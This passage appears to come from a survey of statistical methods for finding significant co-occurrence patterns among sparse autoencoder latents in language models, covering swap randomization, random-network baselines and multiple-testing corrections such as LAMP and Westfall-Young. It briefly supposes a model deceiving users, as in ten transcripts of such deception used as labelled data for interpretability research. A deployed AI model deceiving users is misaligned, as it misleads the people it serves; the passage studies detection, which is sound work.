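| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

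The swap leaves every total unchanged, but {A, C} now occurs on one token instead of two, and {B, C} on two instead of one. A long series of random swaps gives a random table with the original totals. The program must also count a step when it tries a swap that turns out to be impossible. Otherwise, it would too often reach tables that allow many swaps.

Gionis and colleagues illustrate the difference with two 12-row tables that have identical columns for X and Y. X and Y each appear in eight rows and appear together in six, so their lift is 1.125. Those six rows contain an ordinary number of other items in the first table and almost every item in the second. Gionis and colleagues made ten copies of each table and generated 1,000 random versions.

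| Rows that contain both X and Y | Real count | Average after swaps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60 | 52.4 | 0.001 |
| Crowded | 60 | 63.2 | 0.07 |

X and Y have a real association in the first table. In the second, they occur together slightly less often than the totals imply, and the p-value is for a count of 60 or lower. No test that uses only the two columns could distinguish these cases.

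The choice of null model also matters on real data. The next table shows the number of frequent sets of two or more items, with averages over 500 random versions.

| Data | Real | After shuffling columns | After swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses taken by students | 9,687 | 149 | 442 |
| Supermarket sales | 1,384 | 860 | 1,616 |
| Clicks on a news website | 1,436 | 266 | 5,645 |

The supermarket data seem to have a lot of structure when we compare them only with column-shuffled data. But 88% of the real frequent sets are still frequent after swaps, so basket sizes and product popularity account for most of them. The news data have more frequent sets after swaps than before, which Gionis and colleagues read as a sign that many groups of pages exclude one another. An SAE with a lot of absorption might also have more frequent sets after swaps, and the total count would then hide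 its positive patterns. It is safer to compare each pattern's support with its own distribution after swaps.

Swaps add little for a TopK SAE when each row is a token, because the SAE activates the same number of latents on every token. With 64 active latents per token, all equally common, the average lift after swaps would be about 63/64, or 0.98, because each active latent leaves only 63 places for the others. Swaps matter much more when each row is a document. In the earlier example of short and long documents, two unrelated latents had a lift of 1.64 only because document length varied. If the other latents are also nine times as common in long documents, the swapped tables will have a lift of about 1.64 too, so the two latents will no longer appear associated.

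Hämäläinen and Webb point out that swaps make sense only if the columns are similar in kind, so a column for "the model refused" shouldn't be mixed with columns for latents. Some tables allow few swaps or none, which gives a large p-value even for a real pattern. Swapping also treats all rows as interchangeable. Neighboring tokens aren't independent, so p-values for tables of tokens can be too small.

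Computing time is a smaller worry. Gionis and colleagues' largest table had 10.4 million ones, and a modest Perl program on a computer of the time took 13 minutes to produce each random version. A table of a million tokens with 64 active latents each would have 64 million ones.

### Holding known patterns fixed

Once a researcher has accepted a pattern, other patterns may follow from it. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues, 2009) therefore adds accepted patterns to the null model. In its example, a table with nine rows and eight items, six itemsets have p-values below 0.05 when only the row and column totals are fixed. The paper then also fixes the supports of {A, B} and {B, H}.

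| Itemset | p-value with totals fixed | p-value with {A, B} and {B, H} fixed too |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.044 | – |
| {B, H} | 0.041 | – |
| {A, B, C} | 0.023 | 0.229 |
| {A, B, H} | 0.004 | 0.683 |
| {B, C, H} | 0.015 | 0.222 |
| {A, B, C, H} | 0.003 | 0.170 |

The four larger sets had the smallest p-values, but the two pairs are enough to explain them. This method extends the idea of non-derivable itemsets. If the supports of smaller sets exactly determine the support of a larger one, every random table that preserves those supports gives the larger set the same support, so its p-value is 1. The method also lets us drop sets whose support is not fully determined but is unsurprising given the smaller sets. Applied to latents, it would show whether a group of three that fire together is a pattern in its own right or a by-product of two linked pairs.

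Hanhijärvi and colleagues proved that sampling tables with exactly the right supports is intractable in general, so their program matches the supports only approximately. It always accepts a swap that leaves the supports at least as close to their targets, and accepts a swap that adds an error of 1 with a probability of about 1.8%. Fixing more supports in the null model can add patterns to the list of significant ones as well as remove them. In data recording which fossil species occur at which sites, 60 pairs became significant only after the program fixed the supports of some other pairs.

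The null model can also include clusters of rows, by allowing swaps only within a cluster. In the fossil data, nearly 700 pairs of species were significant when only the totals were fixed, but none were after Hanhijärvi and colleagues also fixed three clusters of sites. In a table of university courses, the number fell from 377 pairs to 57. One surviving pair was an English reading course and an English oral test, which aren't specific to any program of study. For latents, fixing clusters of texts could separate pairs that only share a topic from pairs with a closer link.

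But finding the clusters in the same table that is being tested can build the pattern into the null model. In the nine-row example, one cluster consists of the four rows that contain A. B occurs in three of those rows and nowhere else. Swaps within the cluster can't change how often A and B occur together, so the p-value for {A, B} is 1 whatever the reason for the link. Grouping texts by their source, such as code, news or recipes, would avoid this problem.

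### Labels and confounders

Many claims in interpretability link latents to a label, such as whether the model refused a prompt. The standard null model shuffles the labels among the prompts and leaves the latents unchanged. This preserves all the latents' associations with one another, including those that arise because some prompts activate many latents. Gionis and colleagues mention its use in medical genetics, where researchers shuffle the labels "patient" and "healthy control" among people.

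Shuffling labels doesn't control for confounders. For example, a group of latents might fire mainly on prompts about hacking, which the model refuses more often than prompts about chemistry.

| Prompts | Number | Latents fire | Model refuses | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 64 |
| Chemistry | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 50 |

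Across all prompts the link looks strong, but within each subject it doesn't exist. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test holds the subject constant by comparing each group with its own expected count. If group i has nᵢ rows, of which a share γᵢ have the label, xᵢ contain the pattern and aᵢ have both, the test statistic is

T = (Σ(aᵢ − γᵢxᵢ))² / Σ γᵢ(1 − γᵢ)xᵢ(1 − xᵢ/nᵢ)

Treating all 200 prompts as one group gives T = 25.9, which has a p-value below one in a million. With two groups, T is 0.

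Llinares-López, Papaxanthos and colleagues (2015), in *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data*, made this test fast enough for pattern mining. They looked for stretches of DNA linked to three traits in the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. With an ordinary chi-square test, they found 1,069, 26 and 20 significant patterns. When they held the plants' geographic origin constant, the counts fell to 73, 2 and 8. They attributed the difference to false positives caused by origin. This fits their simulations, in which patterns they had deliberately confounded often came out as significant under the ordinary test.

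The same test can reveal links as well as rule them out. In the earlier recipe example, latents for ingredients and quantities looked independent across a million tokens. If we treat recipes as a separate group, the two occur together on 100 tokens instead of the expected 1,000. But the test adds up the differences across groups before squaring them, so a positive link in code and an equally large negative one in prose would cancel out. The researcher also has to think of the confounder before running the test.

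### SAEs on untrained networks

A pattern can pass all these tests and still reveal nothing about what the model learned, because every shuffle starts from a table that the model and the SAE have already produced. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model itself. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents per token on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

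- the trained model
- a model with random numbers in place of all its weights, with the same mean and variance as each original weight matrix
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output)
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word never had the same vector twice

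For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge which examples had the right tokens marked. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models.

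A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Words are sparse, so an SAE can find latents for single words even if the network has learned nothing. The control destroys the consistency between occurrences of a word. Heap and colleagues also measured whether each latent responded to one token or to many different ones. In trained models the variety grew from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in randomized models it stayed low. The usual scores missed this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find only what a random network contains.

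In a table with sentences as rows, latents for "New" and "York" would fire together even in an untrained network, because the words occur together. A swap test would correctly find the pair significant. To show that a pattern comes from the model rather than the text, a researcher would have to run the same search on a randomized version of the model. The latents of two SAEs don't correspond one to one, so this comparison works best for totals, such as the number of significant pairs or the number of bits a set of rules saves.

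### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and tested the SAE. They first built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three designs, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9%.

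Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. This partly justifies support thresholds, since the rare latents they remove may also be the least likely to match a real feature. However, Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another, so the test doesn't measure how well SAEs recover features that co-occur.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. One baseline froze the decoder, so every latent had a random direction. Another let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The last froze the encoder's directions, so training could adjust each latent's threshold but not what it responded to. The table gives the results on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B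 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens.

| | Fully trained | Decoder nearly frozen | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores for detection and editing come from different baselines, whichever did best on each test. Across 30 comparisons with three random seeds each, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on detecting concepts and in 20 on editing. It would be fairer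 to say that the baselines come close, but the margins are uncomfortably small for scores that researchers have used as evidence of real features.

The nearly frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68. A completely frozen decoder from the same kind of random start scored 0.56, so a small amount of learning seems to account for much of the nearly frozen decoder's advantage.

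The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a co-occurrence table, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the table does not use the decoder's directions. This baseline explained the least variance, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. So these results cast less doubt on which latents fire together than on what their directions mean. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

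### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis of a system known to lack a mechanism still produces an explanation.

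Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

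The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- estimation error, where the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers haven't corrected for the number of tests
- misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the system badly
- non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as can happen with circuits
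- a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a probe finds sentiment in the activations and the researchers conclude that the network computes it

The BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. The correlations should vanish after a standard correction, but the probe succeeds because random layers pass on information about the words, and words such as "awful" carry sentiment. Heap and colleagues' result seems to show the same mismatch, since a latent can be easy to explain without reflecting anything the model learned. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because better estimates of uncertainty don't remove it.

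To deal with the mismatch, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomized networks and using the p-value formula given earlier. This changed the conclusions considerably in three tests with 100 randomized networks each. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third test measured how well a probe could read the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variation in location. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than random layers on top of the same embeddings, so the trained layers contributed something beyond the embeddings.

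The formula also keeps the p-value from falling below 1/(B + 1), even if no random network matches the real result. That minimum is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100. The paper argues that the test doesn't need many draws or much compute, since some randomizations take a single pass through the model. SAEs take longer because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 chip per SAE. At that rate, 20 would take ten days and 100 would take fifty. That may be feasible for one claim about a whole dictionary, but a p-value of 0.0099 is far too large for picking individual pairs out of 537 million, once we correct for the number of tests.

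### Objections to testing

Exploratory work arguably needs no test, because its purpose is to produce hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists exploration among the cases where its framework doesn't apply, and much of pattern mining is exploration in this sense. If a researcher uses a list of patterns only to decide which latents to ablate, a false pattern wastes a little time. But if the pattern itself is the finding, the researcher needs to test it on data that played no part in the search. Hanhijärvi and colleagues did this by mining one half of their rows and calculating p-values on the other. Researchers studying a language model can easily get fresh text for such a test.

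Others think the failures come from particular methods, and that better methods will fix them without new statistics. The paper replies that many fixes so far, such as limiting probe capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. If researchers treated these fixes as statistics, they could use them routinely and would notice the problems that remain.

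That reply is mostly right, though the choice of method can matter a lot. In an easier version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. On real activations, however, partly frozen TopK autoencoders again performed nearly as well as the trained one. Without that comparison, TopK would have appeared to solve the problem.

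## Correcting for the number of patterns tested

A good null model makes a single p-value trustworthy, but a search through latents produces many p-values. If a researcher tested all 536,854,528 pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 unrelated latents at a threshold of 0.05, about 27 million pairs would pass by chance.

The remedy is a stricter significance threshold, but one that is too strict excludes real patterns. Much of the research looks for the most lenient threshold that still keeps false positives within the chosen limit.

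### Two ways to count errors

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of reporting at least one false pattern. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported patterns that are false.

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The "max" only prevents division by zero when the list is empty. At an FWER of 5%, there is a 95% chance that the list contains no false patterns. At an FDR of 5%, a list of 1,000 patterns would typically contain about 50 false ones. The FDR is never higher than the FWER, and the two are equal when no real patterns exist, since every pattern on the list is then false.

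Hämäläinen and Webb note that researchers usually prefer to control the FWER when a false discovery would be intolerable, as with a new medical treatment, or when they expect most candidates to be false. The FDR suits exploratory work, where mistakes do less harm. A search through all pairs of latents is exploratory, but nearly all the pairs are presumably unrelated, so this advice supports either choice. It seems better to choose based on how the results will be used. If they only determine which latents to ablate, an FDR of 5% or even 10% is reasonable. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, accepted 10% when screening 512 latents. If the claim is that one particular group of latents signals deception, controlling the FWER is safer.

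### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction controls the FWER by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For all pairs of latents, that gives 0.05 / 536,854,528, or about 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Holm's method is a little more lenient. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

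The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a level α:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m.
3. Report the first k patterns.

With ten invented p-values and α = 0.05, the three methods give different answers.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
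| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | 0.2 or more | 0.005 | 0.0100 or more | 0.030 or more |

Bonferroni selects one pattern, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The third pattern's p-value exceeds its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but the procedure still includes the pattern because the fifth pattern's p-value is within its own limit.

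The gap between the two limits widens when there are many real patterns. If 100,000 pairs of latents pass Benjamini–Hochberg, the largest of their p-values can be about 0.0000093, which is 100,000 times the Bonferroni limit. But around 5,000 of the reported pairs may be false.

Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg needs the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, and latents can violate this. Suppose a researcher tests which latents fire on prompts that the model refuses, and two of the latents never fire on the same prompt. If chance gives one of them more than its share of the refused prompts, fewer remain for the other, so the two tests are negatively dependent. Feature splitting and absorption both produce pairs of latents that never fire together. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli variant allows any dependence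 by dividing the limits by about ln(m) + 0.58, which makes them 21 times stricter when every pair of latents is tested.

Researchers can also divide the permitted error unequally. Hämäläinen and Webb describe Webb's "layered critical values", which give each size of pattern its own share. In a search for pairs and triples, a Bonferroni correction would set a p-value limit of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ for every pattern, because there are 5.9 trillion triples. Reserving half of the permitted 0.05 for pairs raises their limit more than 5,000-fold and only halves the limit for triples. The drawback is that the most significant pattern could be a triple that just misses the stricter limit for triples.

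Tran, Fukuchi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility*, let the user rank patterns by usefulness instead. When their method finds a significant pattern, it skips all the less useful ones, which leaves more of the permitted error for the rest. It found more useful patterns than a standard method in all five of their tasks with real data. But their proof that the FWER stays under control assumes that the p-values of real and false patterns are independent, which they can guarantee when no two patterns share a row. The sets {A} and {A, B} do share rows, so the guarantee doesn't cover the obvious preference for shorter groups of latents.

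### Patterns too rare to be significant

Suppose a model refuses 10 of 50 prompts, and a researcher looks for groups of latents that fire mainly on the refused ones. One group fires on only two prompts, both refused. The probability that two randomly drawn prompts are both refused is 10/50 × 9/49, or 0.037. This is the group's p-value, and no group that fires on exactly two prompts (a support of 2) can have a smaller one.

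For a pattern in x of N prompts, of which n have the label, Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, give the smallest possible p-value under Fisher's exact test. When x is no larger than n, it is

ψ(x) = C(n, x) / C(N, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x things from n. With 10 refusals among 50 prompts, a support of 5 can't give a p-value below 0.00012, and a support of 8 can't give one below 0.00000008.

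Very common patterns have the same problem. If a group of latents fires on 25 of the 50 prompts, its p-value can't fall below 0.00032, even if it fires on all ten refused prompts.

In 1990, the statistician R. E. Tarone observed that patterns that can't reach the threshold can't become false positives, so they don't need to count as tests. If m(δ) is the number of patterns that could reach a threshold δ, the FWER is at most δ × m(δ). The researcher can therefore use the largest δ for which this product is at most 0.05.

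Correcting only for the testable patterns can make the threshold much less strict. With 100,000 patterns, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0000005. In the example, a group of latents would have to fire on at least eight prompts, and the model would have to refuse all eight. If only 400 of the patterns are testable, the threshold rises to 0.05/400, or 0.000125, and a group that fires on five prompts passes if the model refuses all five.

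### How LAMP finds the threshold

Tarone's rule is circular, because the threshold depends on the number of testable patterns and that number depends on the threshold. Computing the threshold directly would also require finding the support of every pattern in the table, which pattern miners try to avoid. Llinares López and colleagues say that data miners largely ignored the idea until 2013, when an algorithm called LAMP (Limitless-Arity Multiple-testing Procedure) made it practical.

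LAMP uses the fact that a pattern's smallest possible p-value depends only on its support. Finding the testable patterns therefore means finding the frequent patterns at some minimum support, which existing programs do well. The next table uses invented counts for the 100,000 patterns, none of which occurs in more than 23 prompts.

| Minimum support | Smallest possible p-value | Patterns with at least this support | Product |
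|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 22,000 | 808 |
| 3 | 0.0061 | 5,000 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.00091 | 1,300 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.00012 | 400 | 0.048 |

The product first falls below 0.05 at a support of 5, so LAMP tests the 400 patterns in that row.

The original LAMP started with a high minimum support and lowered it step by step, running the miner again each time. Later versions start at 1 and raise it during a single run. In the example, the program moves to a minimum support of 2 as soon as it finds any pattern, because one pattern at a p-value of 0.20 exceeds 0.05. It moves to 3 after finding two patterns with a support of at least 2, to 4 after nine with at least 3, and to 5 after 55 with at least 4. At 5 it could accept up to 420 patterns, and only 400 have a support of at least 5, so it stays there without having to list most of the 100,000 patterns.

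LAMP removes the main objection to support thresholds, at least for labeled data. It sets the minimum support from the labels and the error rate, and the rare patterns it discards could not have met its significance threshold.

The basic method needs yes/no items. *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions* (2017) extends it to continuous features by using the order of their values, so it could be applied to SAE latents without a firing threshold.

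### Allowing for overlap between patterns

LAMP still treats overlapping patterns as separate tests. If all 400 testable patterns fired on exactly the same five prompts, they would always have the same p-value, so there would be only one distinct test. But LAMP would set the threshold at 0.000125, and the patterns would be significant only if the model refused all five prompts. For a single test, three refusals out of five would be enough, with a p-value of 0.048.

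Westfall–Young permutation measures the effect of overlap instead of assuming the worst:

1. Shuffle the labels among the prompts and leave the latents unchanged.
2. Calculate the p-value of every pattern with the shuffled labels, and keep only the smallest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Choose the largest threshold that no more than 5% of these smallest p-values reach.

Each shuffle shows how small the smallest p-value in this table could be by chance. If the patterns overlap heavily, their p-values rise and fall together, so the smallest is less extreme and the threshold can be more lenient. In the example of 400 identical patterns, the procedure would accept three refusals out of five. The guarantee also requires the p-values of false patterns to have the same joint distribution whether or not other patterns in the table are real.

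Llinares López and colleagues estimated that, because LAMP ignores overlap, its actual FWER was between a half and a hundredth of the permitted level, depending on the dataset. A researcher who accepted a 5% risk of a false pattern would actually face a risk of between 2.5% and 0.05%, and would miss real patterns because the test was stricter than intended.

Westfall–Young requires a lot of computing time. Reliable results take 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles, and a naive program would mine the table again for each one. An earlier algorithm, FastWY, avoided the repeated mining by storing the list of rows for every frequent pattern, which can require enormous memory.

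Llinares López and colleagues' algorithm, Westfall-Young light, goes through the patterns once and processes all the shuffles at the same time. When it finds a pattern, it counts the labeled rows in each shuffle and looks up the p-values, which it calculates only once because the totals they depend on are the same in every shuffle. If more than 5% of the shuffles now have a p-value at or below the current threshold, it lowers the threshold, raises the minimum support and continues. It finds only the smallest 5% of the minimum p-values exactly, since the others don't affect the threshold.

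To make the comparison fair, they rewrote FastWY in a faster programming language, then ran both algorithms with 10,000 shuffles. The table shows the results for itemsets.

| Result for Westfall-Young light | Cases (of 20) |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 times faster | 6 |
| About 100 times faster | 3 |
| About 10 times faster | 5 |
| FastWY ran out of memory | 6 |

In the other 14 cases, the two algorithms used similar amounts of memory. Westfall-Young light was also faster than FastWY on all 12 collections of graphs, and needed between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory on eight of them. In one search for subgraphs of up to ten nodes in protein data, Westfall-Young light took 3.6 hours, while FastWY had not finished after two weeks.

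It uses one byte of memory per row for each shuffle, in addition to the memory the miner uses. With 10,000 shuffles, that comes to 100 megabytes for 10,000 prompts and 10 gigabytes for a million tokens.

Westfall–Young also works without labels. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) describes how to use it with randomized versions of the whole table, such as those made by swaps. Generating each of these tables takes much longer than shuffling one column of labels.

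### Ten resamples instead of 10,000

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling*, reduced the number of randomized datasets to ten. Their method, FSR, scores each pattern by its leverage, the difference between how often the pattern and the label occur together and how often they would if independent:

leverage(X, Y) = support(X and Y) − support(X) × support(Y)

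Estimating an average takes far fewer samples than estimating the top 5% of a distribution, so FSR averages the highest leverage found in each of the ten datasets. It then adds a safety margin based on a mathematical bound on how far the real value could lie above that average.

Pellegrina and Vandin compared FSR with a permutation method that used 1,000 shuffles on 12 datasets. The permutation method finished on only six within ten days. On those six, both methods accepted all of the 5,000 highest-scoring patterns. When the list was extended to 10,000, FSR accepted over 70% of the patterns on two datasets and all of them on the other four. FSR was about 100 times faster. It took five days on the hardest datasets, and they estimate that the permutation method would have taken a year and a half.

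Shuffling labels keeps the number of refused prompts fixed, which is appropriate if a researcher deliberately collected 10 refused prompts and 40 answered ones. But if the researcher sampled 50 prompts and the model happened to refuse 10, a second sample would probably contain a different number. One version of FSR allows for this variation but uses a stricter threshold.

Pellegrina and Vandin tried the method on a small image network trained to recognize handwritten digits. They took 676 activations from one first-layer filter on 10,000 images and searched for activations linked to the digits 1 and 7, trying different cutoffs for each activation instead of a single yes/no threshold. With the FWER held at 5%, they found high activations down the middle of the image, where these digits have a vertical stroke, and low ones on either side. First-layer activations still resemble the image, so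 this mainly confirms that FSR can find an expected result.

It would suit rare latents less well, because a rare pattern can't have a large leverage. In a table of 10,000 rows where 21.6% have the label, the same share as in the digits, the version with fewer assumptions needs a leverage above 0.012. A pattern in fewer than about 1.5% of rows can't reach that, even if all its rows have the label. For rare latents, Westfall-Young light is worth the extra time.

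### Searches that return different patterns each time

These corrections assume that the researcher can describe all the candidates in advance. That assumption is hard to meet for a greedy search such as ExplaiNN's, or for a pipeline that trains an SAE and then clusters its latents. Such methods return a modest number of patterns from a vast number of possibilities, and the patterns differ on each dataset.

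Hanhijärvi, Puolamäki and Garriga (2009), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery*, correct only for the number of patterns that the algorithm actually returns:

1. Run the algorithm on the real data and give each pattern a score, such as its lift.
2. Run it on many randomized datasets and score whatever it returns.
3. For each real pattern, calculate the share of all returned patterns, real and random, that score at least as high. This is its p-value.
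4. Apply Holm's method to the real patterns.

The method compares scores rather than matching individual patterns, so a pattern doesn't have to appear in the randomized runs. The score must therefore be comparable across patterns. Raw support would be a poor choice because pairs of common latents would always score highest.

The method also requires what Hanhijärvi and colleagues call the minP-property. If we run the algorithm on random data and multiply the smallest p-value by the number of patterns returned, the product should fall below any value t with probability at most t. The property can fail if the highest scores occur mainly in runs that return few patterns, where Holm's correction is mild. It always holds if the algorithm returns a fixed number of patterns, such as the best 200. In other cases, researchers can check it on the randomized data.

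Hanhijärvi and colleagues found that the property held in all their experiments with data on fossils, university courses and supermarket sales. The number of patterns differed greatly between real and random data. For example, a search for association rules found 9,004 in the fossil data, but an average of 577 in shuffled versions of it.

This lets a researcher compare a trained language model with randomized ones pattern by pattern, even though their latents don't correspond. The researcher can run the whole pipeline on each network and compare only the scores.

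The number of randomized networks still limits how many patterns can be significant. If every run returns 200 patterns, 20 randomized networks allow at most one significant pattern, which must outscore every pattern from all 20. With 100 networks, the maximum is five. A researcher who wants a longer list needs either more networks or a form of randomization that takes less compute for most of the testing.

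### Few examples and rare latents

Corrections matter most when labeled examples are scarce, as they often are for the behaviors safety researchers care about. A researcher may have only ten transcripts in which a model deceived a user.

Collecting more ordinary examples can help even when no more cases of the behavior are available. For rare patterns, the smallest possible p-value is roughly (n/N)ˣ, so it falls as the total number of prompts N grows. With 10 refusals among 50 prompts and 100,000 patterns, a group of latents had to fire on at least eight prompts, all refused, to pass the Bonferroni correction. With 10 refusals among 1,000 prompts, firing on four prompts, all refused, would be enough. The added prompts need to resemble the refused ones in subject and style to avoid confounding. A larger table may also contain more patterns, and Llinares López and colleagues note that rare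 labels make more of them testable, which slows the search.

Rare latents are especially hard to test for mutual exclusion, which absorption can cause. If chance alone would make two latents fire together E times, the probability that they never do is about e⁻ᴱ. Zero joint firings is the strongest possible evidence of exclusion, so a pair is untestable until e⁻ᴱ falls below the significance threshold. With a Bonferroni correction over all pairs, E has to reach 23.1. This takes about 6 million tokens for two average latents, each firing on one token in 512, and about 9 billion for two that each fire on one token in 20,000.

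Detecting positive associations between rare latents takes far less data. If each latent fires on 50 of a million tokens, four joint firings are enough to pass the same threshold. But the calculation treats tokens as independent, so four joint firings close together in one text would be much weaker evidence.

### When the sample is very large

For ordinary text and reasonably common latents, the problem is the opposite, because even a negligible association becomes significant with enough tokens. The next table shows the smallest lift between two average latents that would pass a Bonferroni correction over all 537 million pairs, assuming that tokens are independent.

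| Tokens | Joint firings expected by chance | Smallest significant lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 million | 381 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 3,815 | 1.10 |
| 40 billion | 152,588 | 1.016 |

In a sample of 40 billion tokens, as many as Gao and colleagues used for their largest SAE, two latents that fire together 2% more often than chance would pass one of the strictest corrections available. Dependence between neighboring tokens means that a weak association needs more tokens to pass. But even if it reduced the 40 billion tokens to the equivalent of 400 million, two latents that fire together 17% more often than chance would still pass.

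At this scale, small errors in the null model matter more than the correction. In a TopK SAE with 64 active latents per token, two unrelated latents of average frequency have a lift of about 0.98 instead of 1. With 40 billion independent tokens, that deficit has a p-value of around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all latents were equally common, a test against independence with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction would report nearly every pair as a negative association.

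So in very large samples, researchers have to use effect size to choose which patterns deserve attention. They can set a minimum effect before the search and test against it, for example by testing whether the lift is above 2 instead of above 1. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of patterns. A pair of average latents with a lift of 10 has a leverage of 0.00003. Two dense latents that each fire on 20% of tokens have a leverage of 0.004 with a lift of only 1.1, so their leverage is more than 100 times as high. For finding specific relationships between latents, lift is probably the better measure once a test has removed the coincidences.

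A large effect in the table can still correspond to a small effect in the model. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give the example of Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They used a statistical measure of importance with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Both latents had passed the correction, and their ranks didn't predict which would matter when ablated. Guo and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

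## Choosing the latents linked to a behaviour

Interpretability researchers often start from a behavior, such as refusing a request, and look for the latents behind it. Tests of association find latents that fire more often when the behavior occurs. Some of these latents are associated with the behavior only because they fire alongside another latent that carries the information. A statistical method called Model-X knockoffs addresses this problem. Other latents carry the information themselves, but ablating them hardly changes the behavior. Identifying these requires intervening in the model, or at least estimating what an intervention would do.

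### What a latent adds to the others

Suppose a latent for "terrible" fires mainly on negative film reviews, and reviewers who write "terrible" tend to complain about the acting. A latent for acting will then also fire more on negative reviews, even if it adds no information about the verdict once we know whether "terrible" appears. An ordinary test of each latent separately would report both as linked to the verdict, with or without a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

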